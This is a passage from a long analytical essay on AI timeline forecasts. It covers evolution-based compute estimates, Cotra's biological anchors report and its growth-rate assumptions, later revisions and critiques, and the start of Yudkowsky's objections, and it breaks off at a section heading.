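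The limit would cover finding the program as well as running it. In *The Singularity and economic history*, the physicist Steve Hsu (2011) complained that most analyses covered only the computation needed to simulate a brain, not the computation needed to evolve one. He thought evolving one would take so much computation that AI looked remote even if Moore's law continued for a long time. He thought the best hope was to cheat by copying the brain that evolution had already produced.

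### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first, from Moravec, is that engineers should be able to find what evolution found by blind trial and error, just as people learned to fly long after birds, bats and insects did. Making this argument requires no figures, but it does require assuming that engineers are good at finding solutions. The second is that computers will soon be fast enough to run evolution itself, which anyone can check with arithmetic.

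Shulman and Bostrom started their count with the first nervous systems, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They counted neurons rather than animals, because testing each candidate usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary search, and testing a brain means running it.

About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they would have 10^24 in total. This is probably too high, because many insects have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, giving 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with at most a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

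The total computation is the number of neurons times the computation needed to simulate one neuron for a billion years. This total determines how fast a machine must be to finish in one year. Japan's K computer, the fastest supercomputer at the time, performed 10^16 FLOP/s, and Shulman and Bostrom assumed that computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years.

| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Machine speed needed | Years of Moore's law |
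|---|---|---|---|
| In groups | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 121 to 127 |
| Very simply | 1,000 | 10^37 | 141 |
| With realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 161 |
| As many separate compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 181 to 188 |

The paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but its inputs imply a low end of 10^34. This affects its conclusion that a century of Moore's law would not be enough. Computing power would grow by 15 orders of magnitude in that time, which would just about reach 10^31 but fall a thousandfold short of 10^34.

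Colossus 2 is about 150,000 times as fast as the K computer, though at lower precision and for far more money. It is still 43 doublings short of the easiest row, which would take about 72 years if only price-performance improves.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra's 2020 report uses the computation of evolution as one of its biological anchors, quantities from biology that serve as guesses at how much computation it takes to train transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). She gave this anchor a weight of 10%. Her calculation, which Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, reproduces in full, is

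10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over the whole period was about as small and as numerous as a nematode, a tiny worm. Biologists estimate that between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at once. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so at roughly one operation per synapse per second, each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, and all of them together perform about 10^25. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to nearly as much, but Cotra did not base the average on them because for most of the past there were few people or none. For the length of the period, she used both 600 million and a billion years, or about 2 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^16 seconds.

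Shulman and Bostrom's figures are the speeds needed to finish in one year. Converted to total computation, the range in the table is 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP, and Cotra's estimate is just below it. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so her figure works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would have performed 3 × 10^42 operations in 10^16 seconds, only about 30 times her total.

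Most of the uncertainty is about how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Plausible values for the computation this takes differ by ten orders of magnitude, a range that hardware would take 56 years to cross if its performance doubled every 1.7 years. The number of nematodes is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, equivalent to 11 years of hardware growth, and the uncertainty in the length of evolutionary time is equivalent to about one year.

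By Cotra's estimate, animal brains did as much computation every 50 seconds as it took to train Grok 4. Colossus 2 would need about two trillion years to do the full 10^41 FLOP. Training compute would have to double 47 or 48 times from Grok 4's level to reach that total, which would take about 81 years if budgets stay level. At the recent pace of one doubling every 5.2 months, it would take 21 years, but the cost of a training run would rise about 160-billion-fold. A run that cost $1,000 at the start would end up costing more than the world economy produces in a year today.

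### What one success can show

These totals assume that running evolution once is enough, but Shulman and Bostrom's main concern is that it might not be. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who studies their own planet's past will find that it evolved there, because planets without intelligent life have nobody to study them. This is called an observation selection effect. If intelligence evolved on Earth through extraordinary luck, engineers might have to simulate a vast number of planets before one produced anything intelligent.

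Philosophers have not settled how much we can infer from our own existence about the odds of intelligence evolving. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, because they exist, they should favour theories on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. On heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and on tails, a thousand. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, you start with even odds and end up thinking heads is 100 times as likely, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails. If you add self-indication, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times as many people, and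 learning your room number brings you back to even odds.

If the easy and hard cases start out equally likely, applying self-indication to evolution makes the easy case 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one. Even evidence favouring the hard case by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. But self-indication doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because civilisations would then appear early in a planet's life, and ours took 4.5 billion years.

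The self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, would support the argument from evolution with almost no evidence about evolution itself, which is a reason to be suspicious of the assumption. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is even a slight chance that infinitely many observers like us exist has to become certain that they do. With the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that humans exist is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so the answer has to come from the details of the evolutionary record.

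### Octopuses and locks

The selection effect guarantees only that each necessary step happened once, among our own ancestors, so it gives no reason to expect the same ability in other lineages. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million years ago. Intelligence at that level evolved several times, so it probably isn't very hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

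In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to read this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from crows or chimpanzees to humans may be hard, or the early ancestor may, by luck, already have had an unusually good brain design. Eyes show how the last possibility could work. They evolved separately in many animals, but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

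The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took most of Earth's habitable period to evolve, and that somewhat over a billion years of that period remain. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the time evolution naturally needs happened to match the Sun's lifetime, and concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

Hanson illustrated such luck by imagining people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Some of the locks take 10 or 100 hours on average. Among the few people who finish in time, each hard lock takes about equally long, and about that much time is left over at the end. Suppose evolution had to get through n hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of finishing them all by time t is then proportional to t^n. Humans arrived after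 about four-fifths of the available time. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of the successful planets would have finished that early. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 it would be one in five billion.

There were probably only a few hard steps in the evolution of intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one came after humans and chimpanzees separated. This limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. If people have only an hour to pick a lock, those who succeed will take about the same time on average whether the lock normally takes ten hours or a million years. A single enormously improbable step, perhaps the first neuron, would therefore fit both the timing of evolution on Earth and the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses.

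The effect on the computing estimate may still be modest. In their 2023 project *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by the researcher Ege Erdil. It uses a model of Hanson's in which about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space, usually after about six hard steps. Because the chance of success grows as the sixth power of time, one simulation about 2,000 times as long as Earth's history would be as likely to succeed as simulating 10^20 planets for the length of that history. Erdil puts the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, which raises the anchor to 10^47 at most. He also gives a reason to make no correction. If everything important to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, and hard steps are some 300 million years apart, that period probably contains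 none.

### The cost of a world

Cotra's total includes only the computation done by brains. Sempere objects that neurons respond to what an animal senses, so predicting their behavior also requires simulating the animal's surroundings. Similarly, training AlphaGo required keeping track of the Go board as well as running the network.

He did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. The game *Minecraft* needs a computer of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a planned supercomputer for weather and climate would have 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and simulate only the atmosphere. Both figures are far below the 10^25 FLOP/s for the brains, but neither simulation includes 10^21 animals eating, moving and burrowing.

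A commenter on the forum version of *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* estimated the effect of simulating the environment as well as the brains. Allowing 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment, less than half of what the brains get, would hardly change the total. Spread over Earth's surface, it would provide about 10^12 FLOP/s for every ten-metre square, comparable to a good graphics card. But if the simulation needs that much computation for every worm, the environment would require seven orders of magnitude more, and the total would rise to about 10^48 FLOP.

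Sempere replied that animals and objects move between squares, so the computers would have to keep the whole world consistent, and that so many interactions would make the work hard to divide among processors. A machine could then nominally have enough FLOP/s and still take decades too long. Another reader pointed out that better learning algorithms wouldn't necessarily reduce the computation needed to simulate physics, so the computation needed for the environment might fall more slowly than the computation needed for the brains.

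Cotra had considered how much computation a training environment would need. Text, images and code take almost no computation to supply, and she understood that game engines used about as much as the programs playing the games. She expected the model to account for most of the computation even in richer worlds, but admitted that this was less clear. Her argument works well for current training methods but is weaker for the evolution anchor, which is supposed to describe what happens if those methods fail.

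The pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose goes further in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, arguing that a true upper limit would have to include every relevant atom, not just neurons. When a person learns something, the brain's computation directly improves the brain, but evolution improves DNA, and a neuron matters only through its effect on survival, just as a heart or a stomach does. Taking 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of a million for everything else and one operation per atom per second gives 10^60 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. (The post says 10^70, apparently by mistake.) Real molecular simulation would add at least another 15 orders of magnitude, because it usually advances in steps of about 10^-15 seconds.

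Erdil started from energy to try to avoid choosing a level of detail. Sunlight supplies Earth with about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. He used Landauer's principle to calculate the maximum number of bit operations this energy could power, then reduced that number by about 11 orders of magnitude, mainly because nature uses far more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum and little of the energy goes to evolution. That left 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, or the human body, which gave 2 × 10^40.

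The near agreement with Cotra is less impressive than it looks. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, so all that sunlight could power 2 × 10^47 operations. Getting a figure near 10^41 requires assuming that less than a millionth of the energy went into computation. Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that a computer may need more energy to simulate an event than the event used. So even if the energy method limits how much computing nature did, it doesn't limit how much computing it would take to simulate nature.

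### Is it still an upper limit?

Although these factors increase the computation needed, engineers could also save a great deal of it. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that keep evolving, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could use smaller populations and test directly for reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom think such improvements would save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they don't know whether that means 5, 10 or 25. They also doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature.

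Current AI is good evidence that engineers can skip most of evolution's search. Language models can write software and prove theorems after training that used less computation than evolution performed in a minute. They still benefit from what evolution produced, because they learn from text written by people with evolved brains, but this is a different shortcut from the one Hsu had in mind.

These savings don't restore a strict upper limit, however. The evolution anchor is attractive because evolution did produce intelligence. Replacing Earth with a small artificial world means relying on a guess about which parts of that history mattered. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the simplest world that could produce intelligence, but gave up, partly because an answer would have defeated the purpose of the anchor.

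Computing power alone may also not be enough, because an evolutionary search needs a set of possible designs. *Biological Anchors External Review by Jennifer Lin* argues that nobody knows how to specify a set that contains a generally intelligent design and that a computer could search efficiently. Evolution could alter how neurons connect, how they change with experience and how the brain develops, which is much more freedom than AI developers usually give their programs.

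If simulating the environment is included, 10^41 FLOP is not an upper limit on the computation needed to repeat evolution. A faithful copy would take at least 10^60 FLOP, a figure too large to be useful for forecasting. But 10^41 is still a reasonable guess at what would be enough if a crude environment will do and engineers can save about as much computation on the search as they use on the environment. Sempere thought his objection should change most people's forecasts only slightly. It matters more to anyone who relies on the anchor to argue that AI must arrive this century. If budgets stay flat and algorithms don't improve, 10^41 FLOP will be out of reach until about 2106, and adding a graphics card's worth of computation for every worm would delay that by another 40 years.

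## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report and how its growth rates fared

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, compared six guesses at the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI) with a forecast of how much computation developers could afford each year. One of the six, the evolution anchor, carries only a tenth of the weight in her forecast. She asked when a developer could afford to train one very large model that, running in many copies, would count as transformative, which is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the report, treats her answer as a soft upper limit on when TAI will arrive, since developers might find a cheaper way to build it.

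Cotra stated every compute requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. Later algorithmic improvements therefore count as growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from those improvements.

### Six anchors

| Anchor | What it takes as the training run | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
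| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, with attempts of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with attempts of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with attempts of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
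| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. A brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP, only a few times what it took to train GPT-3. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher. Epoch AI gives two reasons to think low figures are implausible. Engineered devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and a low figure would have meant that programs like AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, already had a good chance of being transformative.

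The three neural network anchors estimate how much computation it would take to train a model as capable as a human brain using 2020 methods. Cotra assumed that the model would run at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words when reading.

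She then estimated the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and she thought it would need to process only 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. For comparison, a synapse carries roughly 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, people read about four words a second, and a skilled pilot reacts in about a tenth of a second. Dividing 10^16 FLOP per second by both the FLOP per parameter and the inputs per second gives between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

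The training requirement follows from

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds and P is the number of parameters. The last part, K × P^α, is the number of attempts the model needs, and Cotra estimated K and α from the way existing models' appetite for data grows with their size. Her lowest median, about 10^31 FLOP, corresponds to about 10^15 attempts of one second each. With the same number of attempts, a horizon of one hour needs about 4 × 10^34 FLOP, and a horizon of one year needs 3 × 10^38.

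Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. In July 2020 she thought models trained with short horizons could do a good deal of paid work, such as customer service, routine coding and help with research, which might make up more than 5% of human labour. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, and training it might require equally slow feedback. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky suggested that a model that has practised writing the next sentence a million times may be able to write a whole essay by repeating that step, without practising on whole essays. If the hardest tasks can be broken into short steps like this, short horizons are enough.

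The genome anchor keeps the brain's running speed but cuts the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, under a billion. It assumes a search like evolution's, but one that uses gradients (calculated directions of improvement) instead of random mutation. In such a search each attempt lasts years, though having fewer parameters reduces the number of attempts needed.

### Three growth rates and a date

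Cotra's yearly forecasts begin in 2025, because she expected a rapid increase in training compute before then and slower growth afterwards. In her best guess, the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion and gets 4 × 10^17 FLOP for each dollar. After that:

- Spending on the largest run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the output of the largest national economy.
- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and levels off after a millionfold improvement.
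- Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

These equal yearly growth of 1.41-fold, 1.32-fold and about 1.32-fold, which multiply to 2.5-fold growth in effective compute a year, or a doubling every nine months.

The medium-horizon anchor, for example, requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP. A billion dollars buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and five years of algorithmic progress make that equivalent to four times as much, or 1.6 × 10^27. Reaching the requirement takes another 24 doublings, which at nine months each gives a crossing date of about 2044.

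The model repeats this for every possible requirement and, for each year, adds up the probabilities of those that developers could meet by then. Epoch AI reports totals of 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The total reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and Cotra rounded her median to 2050. The median falls later than 2044 partly because more than half the probability lies above the medium-horizon median, and partly because limits on algorithmic progress and spending slow growth in the later decades.

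Cotra thought the model probably gave too high a chance of TAI in the next few years, because something unforeseen, such as regulation, could get in the way. She thought its probabilities for the distant future were too low, because researchers would find other routes to TAI. Karnofsky suspected the forecast was too late overall, mostly because someone might find a far more efficient method than brute-force training. He still kept his own dates close to hers because he preferred to err on the cautious side.

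### Two revisions

Cotra's model leaves out the possibility that AI systems may speed up AI research long before they can do all of it, which could bring forward the arrival of transformative AI considerably. Tom Davidson added this effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Like Cotra, he multiplied software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get effective compute, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs, but he let AI itself affect those rates.

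Davidson's model divides research and the rest of the economy into tasks. As effective compute rises, AI can take over more of them, which adds to the effort going into better chips and algorithms, and investors spend more once they see what is possible. The important quantity is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them, which Davidson's central guess put at four orders of magnitude. In his summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave about a 60% chance that AI would cross the gap in under five years, and a 15% chance of under one year, even if progress is continuous.

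Davidson kept the biological part of the forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a group that makes its own AI forecasts, notes that both his model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, took their training requirement from Cotra's method. The feedback from automation moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median earlier, to 2040. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, and much less to events.

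### Scoring the growth rates

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, revisited Cotra's forecast. He took his figures from John Crox, who had updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. Training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth. This looks like a slip, because 3.6 is also his figure for the actual growth of training compute alone. Cotra's stated rates multiply to 2.5-fold growth. Crox found the same figure in Davidson's model and compared it with actual growth of about twelvefold.

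The difference matters when the gap is large. Alexander describes the distance to be crossed as twelve orders of magnitude. From 2020, that takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's rates would take 30 years, which ends in 2050 and so fits her published median much better. The same sum also shows how much each mistake contributed:

| Training compute, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
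|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87 (Cotra) | 1.32 (Cotra) | 2.5 | 30 |
| 3.6 (actual) | 1.32 (Cotra) | 4.8 | 18 |
| 1.87 (Cotra) | 3.0 (actual) | 5.6 | 16 |
| 3.6 (actual) | 3.0 (actual) | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting only the algorithmic estimate shortens the wait by 14 years, and correcting only training compute shortens it by 12. By these figures, Cotra's training compute forecast was nearly as far off as her algorithmic one, although Alexander says she was close on both spending and price.

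He has the stronger case, though, because the table compares the growth Cotra expected after 2025 with growth that mostly happened before. She had allowed for the earlier boom, forecasting that the largest run of 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26. Her forecast was remarkably accurate for one made five years earlier, when GPT-3 was the largest language model. Over the same five years, her rates for algorithmic progress gave a three- to sixfold gain, while tripling every year gives about 240-fold. Effective compute in 2025 was therefore about 50 to 100 times higher than she had expected, and nearly all of the excess came from algorithms.

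Other forecasters did much worse on spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in such contests, gave a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. They expected spending to take more than eight years to double after that. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million to train. That is more than ten times the superforecasters' figure and between a third and a half of Cotra's $1 billion.

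It is still unclear whether growth in training compute will slow as Cotra expected, but one source of that growth, longer training runs, is likely to run out soon. Epoch AI finds that the time developers spend training a leading language model has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that this accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and on the current trend developers will reach that limit around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips at once, at a higher cost. Alexander lists the length of training runs as something Cotra left out, but her spending forecast partly covers it, because longer runs cost more.

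### One result from image recognition

Alexander reprints the passage in which Cotra explained her algorithmic estimate and said she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image-recognition programs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and stopped each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which means the computation required halved about every 16 months.

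Hernandez and Brown also cited a slightly faster trend in software for solving optimisation problems, where the time needed on fixed hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra's adviser Paul Christiano thought an older survey of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose two to three years, slower than the ImageNet result. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow, well-defined test that many are directly targeting, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with the adjustment, and some to think it should go in the opposite direction.

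Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would still have been far too low without the adjustment. A 16-month halving time is a 1.68-fold gain per year, which shortens the 30-year wait in the example only to 24 years. The larger problem was the choice of test. Alexander cites later research that measured algorithmic progress and found a tenfold difference in speed between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so the obvious improvements had already been made, while the most capable models could still be improved a lot.

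Better estimates began to appear within a few years. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson cited an Epoch AI analysis that shortened the time for ImageNet compute requirements to halve from 16 months to 10, and he suspected that language models were improving faster still. The starting settings of his own model were still close to Cotra's slow rate. Crox and Alexander use Epoch AI's estimate for language models, a threefold yearly gain, which is equivalent to a halving every seven or eight months.

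That number is much less certain than a count of chips or dollars. Some critics think it mixes up making existing models cheaper to run with making new ones better, and Crox used a gain of only 1.5-fold a year in his pessimistic scenario. He also considered that training models to reason at length might have raised the gain to tenfold a year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute, the lower gain would cross twelve orders of magnitude in about 16 years and the higher gain in about 8.

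Part of the difficulty is that the value of an algorithmic improvement depends on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats older designs on large training runs but does worse on small ones, so a comparison of small models misses most of its value. Other improvements come from careful tuning of a single model and don't carry over to the next.

### What the critics had noticed

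The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued early on that the whole report restated Moore's law: if computing keeps getting cheaper forever, it will eventually be cheap enough for anything, even simulating evolution. Alexander was never quite convinced by this objection, since a forecast can depend on a trend continuing and still be useful for predicting when something will happen. In Cotra's model, cheaper computing supplies just under a third of the growth in effective compute until spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s, and nearly half of it after that. The objection therefore does little to weaken the forecasts for the next twenty years, but it is a much more serious problem for the claim that TAI has a 78% chance of arriving this century.

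Nostalgebraist also made a smaller point, which turned out to be more important, that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. In a long report, readers can miss how much depends on one or two such guesses.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Cotra gave the training requirement a wide range of possible values but used single numbers for the halving times of prices and algorithms. Varying the growth rates would better show where a forecast is fragile, because an error in a growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait. Hobbhahn thought TAI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040, but gave more weight to much later dates than other forecasters with similar views did. He also guessed, with two more years of data than Cotra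 had, that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed.

A less charitable explanation, raised in the discussion of Alexander's essay, is that Cotra, who worked for a large funder, might have unintentionally adjusted other numbers until the answer sounded reasonable. One commenter pointed out that her 2022 revision made about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, and that together they moved her date in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander answered that she had little freedom with the parameter that mattered, because hardly anyone else had measured algorithmic progress in machine learning by 2020. The calculation with the 16-month rate supports him on that parameter, but it doesn't settle whether she adjusted the others, and the 2022 changes show that the model could have given an earlier date.

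Another critic disputed Alexander's defence of the anchors. Alexander had written that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecaster could keep only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days and get almost the same date. The critic replied that averaging helps only if the procedure that produced the estimates is sound. Because one estimate consists almost entirely of computation by nematodes, the critic argued, readers should trust the others less, even if removing it changes nothing.

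The critic compared the method with estimating the number of car dealerships in the United States from five rough guesses. If each guess is off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is off by a factor of four or five. But Cotra's requirement depends on a horizon length that she could only narrow down to within a factor of a billion, which is too much uncertainty for averaging to offset.

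The same critic thought Alexander was too quick to say that nothing unexpected had happened. Each earlier model in OpenAI's GPT series had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the recent improvement came instead from using more compute when models answer, which Cotra's formula leaves out. Alexander accepts that this changed the trend in 2024 but doubts that it matters on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter supported him, arguing that running a model for long enough on a task eventually costs more than hiring a person.

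### Have the anchors been tested?

According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves the forecast date for human-level AI to 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. He concludes that the structure of Cotra's forecast was sound and that one wrong number ruined the result. If he is right, the biological part of her forecast also looks fairly good.

But Crox changed more than the growth rates. Davidson's model originally reached full automation of the economy around 2040. With the new growth rates alone, it did so in late 2034. Crox then also lowered the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000, and only the two changes together brought the date to late 2028. (His 2030 is an average over several scenarios, some with slower growth in spending.)

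Crox reached 2030 by replacing the biological requirement with a lower one based on AI systems, so his forecast can't count as evidence for the biological requirement. He guessed that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research, estimated the effective compute behind them, and added Davidson's gap between slight and full automation. He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data.

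Alexander judges the anchors by the length of the tasks that AI systems can now complete. They manage most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet human-level AI has not arrived, so he rules out the short-horizon anchor. He thinks a horizon of years is too long as well, because most projects take less time or can pass from one worker to the next. But he confuses task length with Cotra's horizon length, which is how long a model must wait during training to learn whether an attempt went well. A model that gets feedback after every word may still complete a task lasting hours, as in Karnofsky's example of the essay. Models trained mostly on quick feedback now complete long tasks, which if anything favours short horizons.

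A more direct test compares the requirements with the effective compute of existing models. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The table shows when effective compute reaches each anchor's median, first with Cotra's rates and then with 10.7-fold growth continuing from Grok 4. Both columns leave out her limits on algorithmic progress, and the second also leaves out her limit on spending.

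| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's rates | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 2027 | passed by 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2037 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2040 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2044 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2054 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2070 | 2037 |

The last two dates in the right-hand column are probably too early. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year from the $400 million that GPT-4.5 cost, it would reach 1% of American output in about 2032.

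Only the lifetime anchor can be tested so far, and it appears to have been wrong. Developers have trained models with about ten times its median compute estimate, and AI has not yet changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, so its failure does little to undermine her overall forecast. But this result depends on the disputed estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, Grok 4 would still fall short of 10^28 FLOP.

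David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander republished in *Open Thread 422*, found a problem that makes any such comparison doubtful. Cotra had estimated that machine-learning systems were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this on comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and on the energy efficiency of a graphics chip. Most of this evidence has nothing to do with the state of algorithms in 2020, so someone using it in 2000 or 2040 would get much the same figure.

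That figure has to apply to 2020, because the model counts algorithmic progress from then. At Cotra's rate, moving the start by twenty years changes the requirement by a factor of about 250, well beyond the factor of ten that she allowed in either direction. Correcting the rate to a threefold gain per year makes this weakness much worse, raising the factor to more than three billion. It affects the neural network anchors less, because Cotra related their tenfold allowance to how sophisticated the architectures of 2020 seemed, though she had no measurement to base it on.

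The corrected rates therefore leave most of the anchors untested, and will also make the anchors harder to tell apart. The short- and long-horizon medians were 17 years apart at Cotra's rates, but are only five years apart at 10.7-fold growth a year. The choice of horizon therefore mattered a good deal at her rates, though Alexander says it hardly matters over such a large range. If transformative AI arrived in 2031, it would fit the medium-horizon anchor well, but it would also fit a compute requirement a hundred times higher or lower that had nothing to do with brains.

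## Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against the method, and the replies

Correcting Cotra's growth rates helps only if a biological quantity is a reasonable target. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and has written about AI timelines since he was sixteen, argued that it isn't. The essay is a dialogue in which he debates Moravec in 1988, Kurzweil in about 2004, a stranger in 2006 who has added up the computation done by evolution, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. He invented most of his opponents' lines.

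The argument rests on three premises:

1. Brains, evolution and engineered systems use computation in very different ways, so a figure for one does not fix the figure for another.
2. The computation that AI needs depends on how much its builders know, and knowledge they lack can change the amount by many orders of magnitude.
3. Nobody can measure that knowledge or predict how fast it will grow.

Yudkowsky concludes that a biological estimate says very little about when AI will arrive, however carefully someone works it out.

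### Twenty watts

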